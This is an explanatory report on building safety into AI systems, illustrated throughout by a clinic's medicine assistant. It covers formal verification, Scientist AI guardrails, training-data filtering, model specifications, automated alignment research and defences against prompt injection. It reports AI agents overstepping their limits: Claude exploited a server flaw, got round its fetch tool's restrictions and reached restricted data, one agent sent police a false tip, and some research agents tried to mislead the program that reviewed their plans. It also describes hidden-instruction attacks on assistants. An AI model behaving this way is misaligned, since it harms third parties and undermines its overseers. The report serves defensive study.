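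If one request in 10,000 involves an out-of-date record, the chance that none of a month's 2,000 requests does is $(1-0.0001)^{2000}$, or about 0.82. The clinic can then be sure of only an 82 per cent chance of a month without a violation, instead of 99.8 per cent, even though the proof is correct. Keeping the records up to date would do far more for patients than adding a third program.

The method suits rules about actions much better than rules about advice. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who receives it, so the world model would need enormous detail. Requiring the chatbot never to give advice it "believes" to be harmful doesn't solve the problem, because developers cannot reliably extract beliefs from an opaque model. For an AI that diagnoses diseases, the world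 model would have to cover human physiology and the environmental causes of illness. They consider other guarantees achievable much sooner, such as that nobody can log in to a computer without the right credentials, or that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens.

#### Can anyone write the world model and the specification?

Even for a booking system, the world model has to include patients, and nobody can predict what a patient will do. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the model can contain a range of possible behaviour, and the verifier can check that the system is safe across the whole range. For example, the assistant would have to be safe whether or not patients mention painkillers they bought at a supermarket, so the clinic would not have to estimate how many do. This works if the assistant can ask patients what they have taken. If asking does not help, for instance because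 a patient has forgotten, the only safe answer may be to refer the patient to a pharmacist.

Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. The clinic's records illustrate this, because the formula revealed a weakness that was already there. Another of their replies is that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then accurate world models must be possible. That may be true, but it is less helpful here, because an assistant can recommend a dangerous dose without an accurate model of a child's body.

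A precise specification can also leave out what matters. Even if the clinic proved that every request matches the patient's current record, the assistant would still request a medicine that is dangerous to take with the supermarket painkiller. Developers often use a measurable stand-in for harm, and a system that optimises hard for it can satisfy it and still do harm. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the system should do, and that AI could help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two of them disagree. This would save the pharmacists time, but they would still have to decide which specification was right.

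The objection that proofs take too much labour is weakening as AI improves. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledged that proving even fairly simple properties of software took highly specialised work, but expected AI to take over much of it. They added that nobody would need to read the proofs, because a program of a few hundred lines can check them.

AI may soon make it very easy to prove that the clinic's assistant meets its specification, but the proof will be no better than the specification and the world model behind it. The pharmacists could still discover that they had specified the wrong thing.

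### How the Safeguarded AI programme changed

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded this approach since 2024 through a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple originally directed. The programme set out to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifiable "gatekeeper".

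The plan included paying a team to develop specialised AI that could use the programme's mathematical tools, but ARIA abandoned the selection of that team just before applications closed. In ARIA's November 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work into the tools.

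ARIA later cancelled a second round of funding for uses in physical systems. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, events had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI "might not be made openly available". Nora Ammann has since succeeded Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple remains a technical adviser. In the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely.

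The programme now focuses on open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents write software and prove it correct. ARIA is also spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. In an earlier project on medicine supply chains, a team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built a library of mathematical models, which it is now testing with companies.

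This aim is narrower than the original. A proof about a program that an AI wrote does not show that the AI is safe to use for anything else. But it could be more useful to a clinic in the near future, because a proved program for checking prescription requests would work with whatever model the network had chosen. Ammann acknowledges that as proofs become easier to produce, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, so part of the programme aims to help people write and audit them. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

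### Scientist AI

Dalrymple and colleagues let developers build the AI however they like, as long as it passes the verifier. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes changing the AI itself. Its "Scientist AI" would be highly intelligent but have no goals, and it would estimate probabilities instead of taking actions. One part would generate theories that could explain the available data, and the other would use them to answer questions such as "How likely is it that this patient has been taking both medicines?"

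The idea is a response to how developers train today's models. A model trained to continue human writing may pick up human drives, including self-preservation. Fine-tuning on people's ratings then rewards answers for their effect on the rater. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes two changes to training meant to prevent these problems.

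The first change is to separate facts from claims. If someone on a forum writes that a painkiller is safe for babies, the training data records only that this person wrote it. The model has to estimate from all the evidence whether the painkiller is safe. The second change is that training never rewards a prediction for what happens after someone uses it, a property called "consequence invariance". A clinic that fine-tuned its assistant to increase the number of patients who returned would break this rule.

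#### Judging another system's actions

A Scientist AI could not book an appointment, but it could serve as a guardrail for an agent that does. Under the 2025 proposal, it would generate the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, estimate the probability that a proposed action would break at least one of them, and reject the action if that probability is too high. For instance, the clinic's rule about stopped medicines might or might not cover a medicine that a doctor has paused for a week before surgery. If the request would probably break the rule when paused medicines are included, the guardrail would block it and could refer the case to a person.

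Blocking an answer can also cause harm, and the 2026 version takes this into account. Let $p$ be the probability of harm if the system gives an answer, and $p_0$ the probability if it withholds it. The guardrail withholds the answer when

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} > \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is a threshold chosen in advance. Suppose an answer carries a 2 per cent chance of harm and silence carries 0.5 per cent. With natural logarithms the difference is about 1.4, so a threshold of 1 would block the answer. If the patient has taken an overdose and silence carries a 40 per cent chance of harm, the difference is about −3.5 and the answer goes out. A fixed limit of 1 per cent would have blocked both answers, with possibly fatal results for the second patient.

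#### Could a predictor acquire goals?

A system that only answers questions still influences the people who act on its answers. If training rewarded it for accuracy over the long term, it might score better by making the world easier to predict. A forecast can also make itself true, for example by affecting an election. The 2025 proposal is therefore to train the model on a fixed set of data, give it no memory between questions, and sometimes ask it what would happen if nobody saw its answer.

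Bengio, Richardson and colleagues add a theorem about the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor by accident:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

To define $R_{\text{shell}}$, they group possible predictors by performance on the training objective, before training has favoured any of them. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most that training could multiply that share. If one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training made such predictors at most 1,000 times more common, the chance of getting one would be at most one in a million.

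Nobody has measured either quantity for a real model of this kind. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ should be tiny because the harms they have in mind require many coordinated errors, which are very unlikely to arise by chance. They argue that $C_{\text{bad}}$ should be small because consequence-invariant training gives a predictor no reward for causing harm. Both arguments are plausible for a plot to escape human control, but they do not apply to a wrong dose, which takes only one error. The theorem also does not cover misuse, manipulated prompts, the safety of any agent built on the predictor, or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

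The work on separating facts from claims is also unfinished, since the 2026 paper sets out what the process must achieve but gives no algorithm for it. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as a complement to independent verification and operational controls, and this seems the right role for it even if the theorem's assumptions hold.

### What LawZero has built, and who would use it

Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal, in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. LawZero began with $40 million from philanthropists. The Korea Times reported in September that the governments of Canada and Germany had given it C$300 million (*'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). LawZero (2026) also announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker Nvidia to train and evaluate the main components of Scientist AI.

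By late 2026 LawZero had published theory and some experiments, but no working Scientist AI. In one experiment, listed on LawZero's *Research* page, researchers disturbed the internal activity of existing language models at a particular sentence, and the models could easily detect which sentence it was. Developers use one of these kinds of disturbance in training, so the researchers suggest that models might be able to tell when they are being trained. Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check* says that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail for other companies' systems.

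Starting with a guardrail is also LawZero's best answer to the problem of commercial demand. The leading AI companies are building agents because customers want work done, and few will pay for a system that only estimates probabilities. A guardrail lets a company keep its agent, but keeping the agent brings back the risks that Scientist AI was designed to avoid. According to the 2025 proposal, more research is needed on whether a guardrail would work against an agent that hides its goals. Companies would also have to accept an extra check that costs money and sometimes blocks what a customer wants. ARIA lost confidence in an agreement on gatekeepers, which suggests that some companies will not accept such a check voluntarily.

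A clinic network has more freedom than an AI company because it can find out how much its patients want an agent. The network could launch the assistant with approved leaflets and two ordinary forms, then count how many patients give up when they have to leave the conversation to fill one in. If only a few do, a receptionist can help them, and the network does not need an agent.

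## Building safety into data and training

If the clinic network lets a language model write answers about medicines, it will depend on choices the model's developer made about data and training. The first choice is what data to leave out.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer who doesn't want a model to help anyone make a weapon can train it to refuse, or try to keep it from learning how. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning biology that could contribute to a weapon. They used the subjects covered by WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test, as a stand-in for the dangerous knowledge. The test's questions are related to biological threats but harmless themselves, so researchers can work with them openly.

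The filter starts with a word search. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on the target subjects, and a program searched every training document for them. About 92 per cent of documents passed this check and stayed in the training data. A small classifier then sorted the documents containing two or more of the terms into those about the target subjects and those about ordinary biology that happened to mention a pathogen. Because the word search takes little computing and cleared most documents, filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing that training took.

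O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained one model on all the data. For another, they deleted every document that the word search had flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.4 per cent of the main training data. They filtered a third model's data the same way until the final phase of training, when they used the classifier to restore about half of the flagged documents.

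Someone who always picked the longest answer would score 46 per cent on WMDP-Bio, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and built a harder version in which the model never sees the options together. The filtered models did about as well as chance on the harder version. The researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

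O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the filtered knowledge through fine-tuning. Resistance to this matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can fine-tune. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining have usually failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about the target subjects. O'Brien and colleagues point out that this is not a large amount of fine-tuning in absolute terms, since an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. Good training text may be harder to get. Creating the WMDP data and tests cost more than $200,000, and collecting material that was actually dangerous would probably take more expertise.

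Filtering does not help when someone supplies the missing information in the conversation. The researchers tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract, because filtering had removed facts but not their ability to understand text. An agent with a search tool could find such text itself. **Circuit breaking**, a kind of fine-tuning that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, stopped models from using the abstracts and worked best when combined with filtering. No model resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the text.

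This weakness is useful for a clinic. If a developer filters out text about poisons, the word search would probably also remove many pages about overdoses, which the clinic's assistant needs to recognise. The network could restore much of that knowledge by putting approved leaflets in the conversation. For science with both good and bad uses, O'Brien and colleagues similarly suggest that a company that keeps its weights private could open a database to trusted users only.

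These small research models had not been trained for conversation, and the test measured only recall of facts, which is just part of what someone would need to make a weapon. Even so, the result is strong evidence that a developer can remove a narrow body of knowledge with few extra resources. Trying to replace that knowledge with falsehoods, by adding documents that a language model had rewritten to contain errors, showed no convincing benefit over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous subjects.

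### Filtering out child sexual abuse material

Some of the most specific public promises about training data concern child abuse. In April 2024 Thorn, a non-profit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse, and All Tech Is Human, which works on responsible technology, set out principles in *Safety by Design for Generative AI*. Ten companies committed to the principles: Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI (Polgar, 2024, *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies*). Invoke, which makes image-generation software, joined later that year.

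The companies promised to avoid sources known to risk containing abuse material, to find and remove any that gets in, and to report confirmed cases to the authorities. Removal isn't enough, because an image model trained on both innocent pictures of children and adult sexual images can combine the two to produce abuse images, even if its training data contained none. The companies promised to address this problem too.

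Thorn's first annual progress report, by Portnoff and Simpson (*Safety by Design*, 2025), covers the year to April 2025 and shows uneven progress:

- Google said that it had found abuse material in 2025 while preparing training data, and had reported it to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.
- Meta said that it filtered every dataset except those that people had fully reviewed or that came from platforms with adequate protections.
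- Anthropic was still setting up a system to compare images with lists of known abuse material, though it released no models that produce images, video or audio in that period.
- OpenAI said in a single sentence that it took steps to remove such material.
- Amazon, Microsoft and Stability AI relied on reports they had already published.

Thorn did not audit these claims. Mistral AI reported that it had audited and updated 100 per cent of its datasets, but Portnoff and Simpson explain in a footnote that the figure refers to its filter for adult content. Such a filter can miss abuse images in which nobody is nude, although removing all nudity does remove half of the dangerous combination of sexual content and images of children.

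Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a shorter companion article, similarly concludes that developers need tools made specifically for detecting abuse material, and that more of them need a plan for the combination problem. In September 2025, a working group at IEEE, an engineering standards body, voted to send a draft standard on child protection in AI to ballot. Thorn (2025) hopes that standards will make outside audits possible, which would be considerably better than having companies describe their own filters. Thorn has also released a protocol with the UK AI Security Institute that adds new practices to the original principles.

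### Adding text that teaches a model how to respond

Removing harmful text can also make a model less safe. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, found this when they trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of the same web data. They first scored the text for harm from 0 to 5, using a language model and a classifier that had learned from 10,000 labelled examples, and taking the higher of the two scores. They then tried four additions:

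- **Rewritten text.** A language model rewrote mildly harmful pages (scores 1 to 3) with explanation and context. A page with a photograph of a lynching, for instance, became a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child.
- **Refusals.** The most harmful pages (scores 4 and 5) became dialogues in which someone asks for something harmful and the assistant politely declines, with a reason.
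- **Moral education.** A language model turned those dialogues into articles about why the behaviour does harm.
- **Warning tags.** The researchers inserted a special marker at random points in harmful text, so that the model would learn to associate the marker with harm. When the finished model writes an answer, a program can then discard continuations that make the marker likely to come next.

All the models also had ordinary safety fine-tuning after pretraining. The researchers then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems and measured how often harmful requests succeeded, to see how much of the safety remained.

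| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe text and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, with warning tags | 8.4% |

Maini and colleagues explain the result in the second row by saying that a model doesn't learn how to respond to harmful material it has never seen. The additions helped a lot, but because each row adds to the one before, the figures don't show how well each would work alone. The tags seem to need to be introduced early. When the researchers introduced the tags only in fine-tuning, about 30 per cent of harmful requests succeeded.

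A model can score well on such a test by refusing too much. Maini and colleagues are inconsistent about this. Their introduction mentions a modest drawback, but they found no apparent drawback when they tried harmless requests that looked harmful. A clinic would need to check this separately, because questions about overdoses or drug interactions can easily look harmful.

The result appears to contradict *Deep Ignorance*, where filtering worked. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from the Maini study and found that the filtered ones were not consistently better at resisting hostile fine-tuning. They suggest filtering's success depends on what the developer is trying to remove. Precise scientific facts come from few documents, so a filter can remove them. A tendency, such as being rude or complying with harmful requests, doesn't depend on any particular fact, and a model can learn it from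 almost anywhere in its training data.

This is still a hypothesis, but it fits both sets of results. If it is right, filtering is unlikely to produce a model that stands firm when a patient proposes doubling a missed dose, because agreeing too readily is a tendency. The model has to learn to stand firm from examples of someone disagreeing well. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) examines when those examples should appear.

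### Writing down how the model should behave

To create examples of good behaviour, developers need an idea of what good behaviour is. The leading developers now write theirs down, OpenAI in its Model Spec and Anthropic in its constitution.

A developer has to turn either document into training data, because the model's software doesn't enforce the text as a set of rules. One way is to have a language model write conversations in which a principle matters, produce several answers to each, and grade the answers against the document. Training then makes answers like the best ones more likely. To teach the principle that an assistant should find out who will take a medicine before stating a dose, the conversations might include a tired parent, a carer asking for someone else and a patient who finds the question annoying. A model trained this way will usually ask, but it isn't guaranteed to.

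OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company did so because more capable models increasingly need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The Spec still has an order of authority, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, companies that build applications give instructions within them, and users direct the model within both.

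Under this order, if the clinic network instructs its assistant always to ask who a medicine is for, a patient cannot make it skip the question by saying it doesn't matter. But the network couldn't instruct the assistant to talk patients out of emergency care if that would cross one of OpenAI's safety boundaries.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new Model Spec similar in substance to the old one. One change could matter for agents. The principle that a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions used to belong to the highest level of authority, but users can now override it. A clinic that wants its agent to report every prescription request should therefore say so in its own instructions.

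The Spec also says that when a person may be making a mistake, the model should raise consequences they have overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its own prediction of what they would decide on reflection as a decision they have made. Mowshowitz mainly objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what to do in hard cases. That is a serious fault in a document meant to shape training. It is easy to decide how to respond to a patient who asks to take ten times the normal dose, but a clinic's assistant will probably more often face the hard case of a patient who says that a doctor approved a double dose over the phone.

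Anthropic puts more weight on character. *Claude's Constitution* is addressed mainly to Claude and uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because Anthropic expects the model to reason with human concepts. It is the final authority on how Claude should behave, and Anthropic aims to keep its other guidance and training consistent with it. *Claude's new constitution* (2026), the January announcement of the current version, stresses that the document explains the reasons behind the company's intentions. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company says that some specialised models don't fully fit it. A clinic network that buys a specialised medical model should therefore ask which parts apply to that model.

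Mowshowitz describes the difference as rules of action versus virtues, and thinks the October update widened it, partly because OpenAI dropped sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious. Outsiders can more easily tell when a model has broken a rule than when it has acted out of character. But character might work better when no rule fits, which is a large part of OpenAI's own reason for revising its Spec. The two companies' practices may therefore differ less than their documents do. The moral education result in *Safety Pretraining* gives some support to teaching models the reasons for good behavior, although the model was very small and the extra text may have helped in some other way.

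Anthropic says Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution. OpenAI says its current models do not fully reflect the new Spec and that it is looking for training methods that would help them absorb the principles, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*OpenAI重构AI模型指南*, 2026). The clinic can learn from a published document what a supplier is aiming for, which helps it choose one. It still needs its own limit on harmful answers, because "act with care" is no easier to test than "the assistant shall be safe".

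### Training against failures that researchers can measure

AI agents can now do much of the work of finding a training method that reduces a failure, provided a test for that failure exists. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave ten such failures to teams of agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Several would matter at a clinic: giving in to a user's mistaken belief, making claims that a source doesn't support, answering confidently without knowing, and revealing personal information. The others were deception, social bias, power seeking, exploiting a flawed measure of success, complying with disguised harmful requests, and obeying instructions hidden in documents.

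For each failure, five agents worked in parallel on a small open-weight model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one specialised chip, and posted its score for the other agents to see. They repeated this for up to 48 hours. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or use the test questions, and methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions were disqualified.

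The score measures how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closes on each test:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}.$$

If a model admits doubt on 40 per cent of the questions it can't answer, and on 70 per cent after training, it has closed half the gap to a perfect score. Chen and colleagues combined the results of three to five tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes the root matching the number of tests (the cube root for three). A method that closes 90 per cent of the gap on two tests and none of it on the third has an ordinary average of 60 per cent but a geometric mean of zero. This pushes the agents towards methods that change the behaviour generally. When the agents had only one test to work on, the improvement did not carry over to others.

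On all ten failures, the best method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. Most of the gains held up in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the failures didn't disappear. In experiments on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the complete set-up closed roughly a quarter of the gap.

The agents also did better than people, though Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The team asked 28 safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures and gave them up to eight hours each. On all seven, the best agent method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. But the people submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts and so benefits from luck. The difference in cost is perhaps more striking, at about $4 an hour for an agent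 and $150 for a researcher.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from a cheating attempt.

In another experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version reached an alignment score of 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after full training. Published recipes for open-weight models use hundreds of thousands of examples or more. However, the early version had already received some safety training, and the score covers only the same ten failures.

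#### What "well-characterised" leaves out

A failure is well characterised if researchers can describe and measure it. An agent has nothing to work towards when a failure is new, or so rare that tests almost never trigger it. Chen and colleagues add that failures that appear only after an agent has worked for days are also hard to fix this way, because each attempt would take too long. They didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

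The clinic's assistant may have its own failures that no one has measured, such as stating an adult dose before asking who will take it. The network's pharmacists would have to write a test for this failure, probably in several versions, before any agent could work on it.

Some research, such as finding out what a model knows but doesn't reveal, is also hard to grade even when people know what they are looking for. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that agents' work on such problems could look convincing and still contain errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A developer might then release a dangerous model believing it was safe. The success of Chen and colleagues doesn't count against this argument, because they deliberately chose problems where a test could show whether a fix had worked.

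### Fine-tuning someone else's model

A software firm that the clinic network hires to adapt a supplier's model cannot filter the original data, but it can ask what the supplier removed. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that some leading developers mentioned filtering their data for harmful content, but none gave precise details of how much they had removed or how they had checked the result. Maini and colleagues propose that every dataset come with a "report card" showing the amount and kinds of harmful content it contains, and a large customer could reasonably demand one.

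The firm also controls its own fine-tuning data, which can introduce unintended hazards. Suppose it uses old chat messages in which the clinic's pharmacists answered patients. The pharmacists could often see who a medicine was for, so they stated the dose without asking. A model trained on those messages may also give doses without asking who the medicine is for. The firm could rewrite the messages so that the pharmacist asks first, or leave out those that give a dose.

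Even harmless data can weaken a model's existing safeguards. In the Maini study, ordinary models resisted harmful requests well after safety fine-tuning, but further training on school mathematics nearly quadrupled the share of harmful requests that succeeded. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking quickly lost its effect when they fine-tuned models on Wikipedia text, although models trained on filtered data still lacked the knowledge that had been filtered out. A firm that trains a model on the clinic's booking procedures could therefore make it less safe on medicines, even if the training data doesn't mention them.

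Adding safety examples to the same round of fine-tuning should help. Maini and colleagues cite earlier work in which this improved safety without reducing performance, and about one in ten examples in their own safety fine-tuning was a refusal. A small model can generate the examples itself instead of relying on a more powerful one, as it did in 74 per cent of the methods in the study by Chen and colleagues. The work can also be inexpensive. Running five agents for the full 48 hours at $4 an hour each would cost $960, plus the chips, and Chen and colleagues have published their code.

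The firm may not need to fine-tune the model. If it wants the assistant to know facts, such as opening hours or the contents of a leaflet, it can supply them in the conversation. Fine-tuning makes more sense for a habit that instructions have failed to produce, such as asking who will take the medicine. In that case, the firm should ask the model the same dangerous questions before and after fine-tuning, including questions on subjects it didn't mean to change, and keep the original model in case the new one is worse.

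## Limiting what the system can do around the model

Fine-tuning can make the clinic's assistant likely to ask who will take a medicine, but the assistant will still sometimes state a dose without asking. The clinic network therefore needs ordinary software around the model to limit the damage when the model makes a mistake. The network can build and check this software itself, even if another company trained the model.

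### Permissions

The most basic limit is least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) recommend giving an agent no more access than the person it acts for, then removing any access the task doesn't need.

At the clinic, patients would sign in before the assistant could look up anything about them, and the records system would then release only that patient's prescriptions. The assistant could see which appointments are free but not who has booked the others. It could add a repeat prescription to the doctor's queue but not approve it. A patient asking about opening hours wouldn't need to sign in, so the assistant would have no access to records in that conversation.

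The records system has to enforce these limits, because a model with access to every record can open the wrong one, either by mistake or because someone has tricked it. If the network only instructed the assistant to look up no one but the patient it is talking to, the model would probably comply nearly every time, but these errors would still be possible.

### What Claude did on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes what can happen when an agent has more access than it should use. During evaluations and the company's own internal use, Claude took four kinds of unintended action on the web:

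- It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It reached data that a site had restricted to people with an access token or those who paid a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool, which retrieves web pages.

In most cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company described the real-world impact of the cases it had found as minimal.

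*Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), an article on a Ukrainian technology news site, reports that Anthropic's agents had been looking for information online and that one of them sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a killing. Anthropic found the cases in a review that began in July, then switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident it can control its agents. It also acknowledged that its alignment training is not yet sufficient for skills such as searching the web and using a computer.

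The cases support relying on permissions instead of a model's judgement, but they also show that permissions can be badly designed. The fetch tool had technical limits, and Claude found a way around them. A limit works only if it blocks every route to the same result. Disconnecting the computer from the internet does this, but Anthropic can no longer use those evaluations to see how its agents behave on the live web.

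Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published a month earlier, describes the opposite problem. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet.

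The clinic's engineers can check for both problems without involving the model, by using the assistant's credentials to request another patient's prescriptions directly from the records system. If the system returns them, the restriction exists only in the assistant's instructions.

### Confirmation before actions that are hard to undo

Least privilege cannot prevent mistakes in the actions an assistant needs to be able to take, so a person should confirm some of these actions first. Patients can cancel an appointment, so they can confirm a booking themselves with a tap. A prescription is harder to undo once the patient has collected the medicine, so a doctor approves each prescription request.

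If the assistant sends 2,000 requests a month, doctors have to approve about 95 every working day. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and that people who find such checks annoying may stop reading them. To reduce the burden, the network can have software compare each request with the patient's current medicines, the date of their last blood test and the usual interval between prescriptions. The software can then show the doctor the unusual requests separately, with the reason for each.

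The confirmation screen should take the medicine's name, strength and quantity from the request itself. If the model writes a summary for the doctor instead, the summary can look correct when the request is wrong. This could happen by accident or because an attacker has manipulated the model into making a harmful action look safe.

### Separating instructions from untrusted text

A prompt injection is text that makes a model depart from its intended behaviour. A language model in a medical assistant receives the developer's instructions, the patient's message and any attached document as text, and it may treat part of a document as an instruction. A patient could unknowingly upload a letter with hidden text that directs the assistant to send the patient's records elsewhere.

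The danger is greatest when a system combines untrusted text, private data and a way to send data out. *Claude API* (Willison, 2025) quotes Anthropic's warning that its web fetch tool creates this risk. Anthropic recommended using the tool only in trusted environments or with data that isn't sensitive. The clinic's assistant handles health records and text from strangers, so it shouldn't have a general tool for opening web pages.

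Developers can train models to resist prompt injections, and filters can detect some of them. But in 2025, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues thought these measures were unlikely to make general-purpose agents reliably safe as long as the agents relied on the current kind of language model. They proposed limiting the agent so that, once it has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger any harmful action. They described six ways to do this, and the table shows how they apply to the clinic.

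| Pattern | How it works | Example at the clinic | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | "I've run out of tablets" opens the repeat prescription form | The model opens the wrong form |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads any outside text | It plans to look up free appointments and then book one | Outside text changes the details of the booking |
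| Map-reduce | Separate models without tools read one document each and return a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Each hospital letter gets a yes or no for whether it mentions an allergy | A letter causes a wrong answer about itself |
| Dual model | One model uses tools but never reads outside text; another reads the text but has no tools | The second model stores a phone number from a letter, and the first passes it on without seeing it | The stored number is wrong |
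| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program, which software then runs on the outside text | The program finds a date in a letter and looks for appointments near it | The date is wrong |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the patient's message once it has turned it into a request | The model summarises a leaflet without seeing the message | The message leads the search to the wrong passage |

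CaMeL, a framework that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, uses the code-then-execute pattern. Suppose a patient uploads a hospital letter and asks the assistant to book the follow-up appointment it recommends. A planning model sees the patient's request but not the letter. It writes a short program that has a second model find the recommended date in the letter, searches for free appointments near that date, and books the one the patient chooses. The second model has no tools. If someone hid instructions in the letter, the second model might return the wrong date. But the hidden text cannot add a step that requests a prescription or sends out records, because the program was complete before any model read the letter.

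The program also shows which data each action uses. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest this could make human confirmation more effective. For example, the clinic's booking screen could show the patient that the date came from the letter, so they know to check it against the letter.

This restriction prevents the agent from finishing some tasks. If the hospital wants a blood test before the follow-up, the program has no step for booking one, and the planning model can't add one because it isn't allowed to read the letter. The assistant has to ask the patient for a new request or pass the task to a receptionist. How often this happens depends on the work. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect little loss of usefulness for an assistant that handles email and calendars, since the right sequence of actions rarely depends on what the messages contain. An agent that answers questions from a database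 loses more, because it can no longer look at its results and decide whether to search again.

CaMeL does not stop an attack in the patient's own request, because the planning model has to read that request. The clinic's permissions limit the damage, since a patient who tricks the assistant can reach only their own record and a doctor still has to approve any prescription.

None of the six patterns makes the model's medical advice more accurate, but context minimisation can stop the model from inventing advice if it only selects passages from approved leaflets. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a user could still get such a model to leave out a passage about who should not take the medicine. An honest patient might cause the same omission by asking for the dose without the warnings. The clinic could prevent this by displaying the warnings alongside the dose, whatever the model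 selects.

### Input and output filters

If the model writes its own answers, the network can add filters that check patients' questions and the model's answers. These are usually smaller models trained to recognise particular kinds of harmful content. Anthropic has published detailed results for its Constitutional Classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

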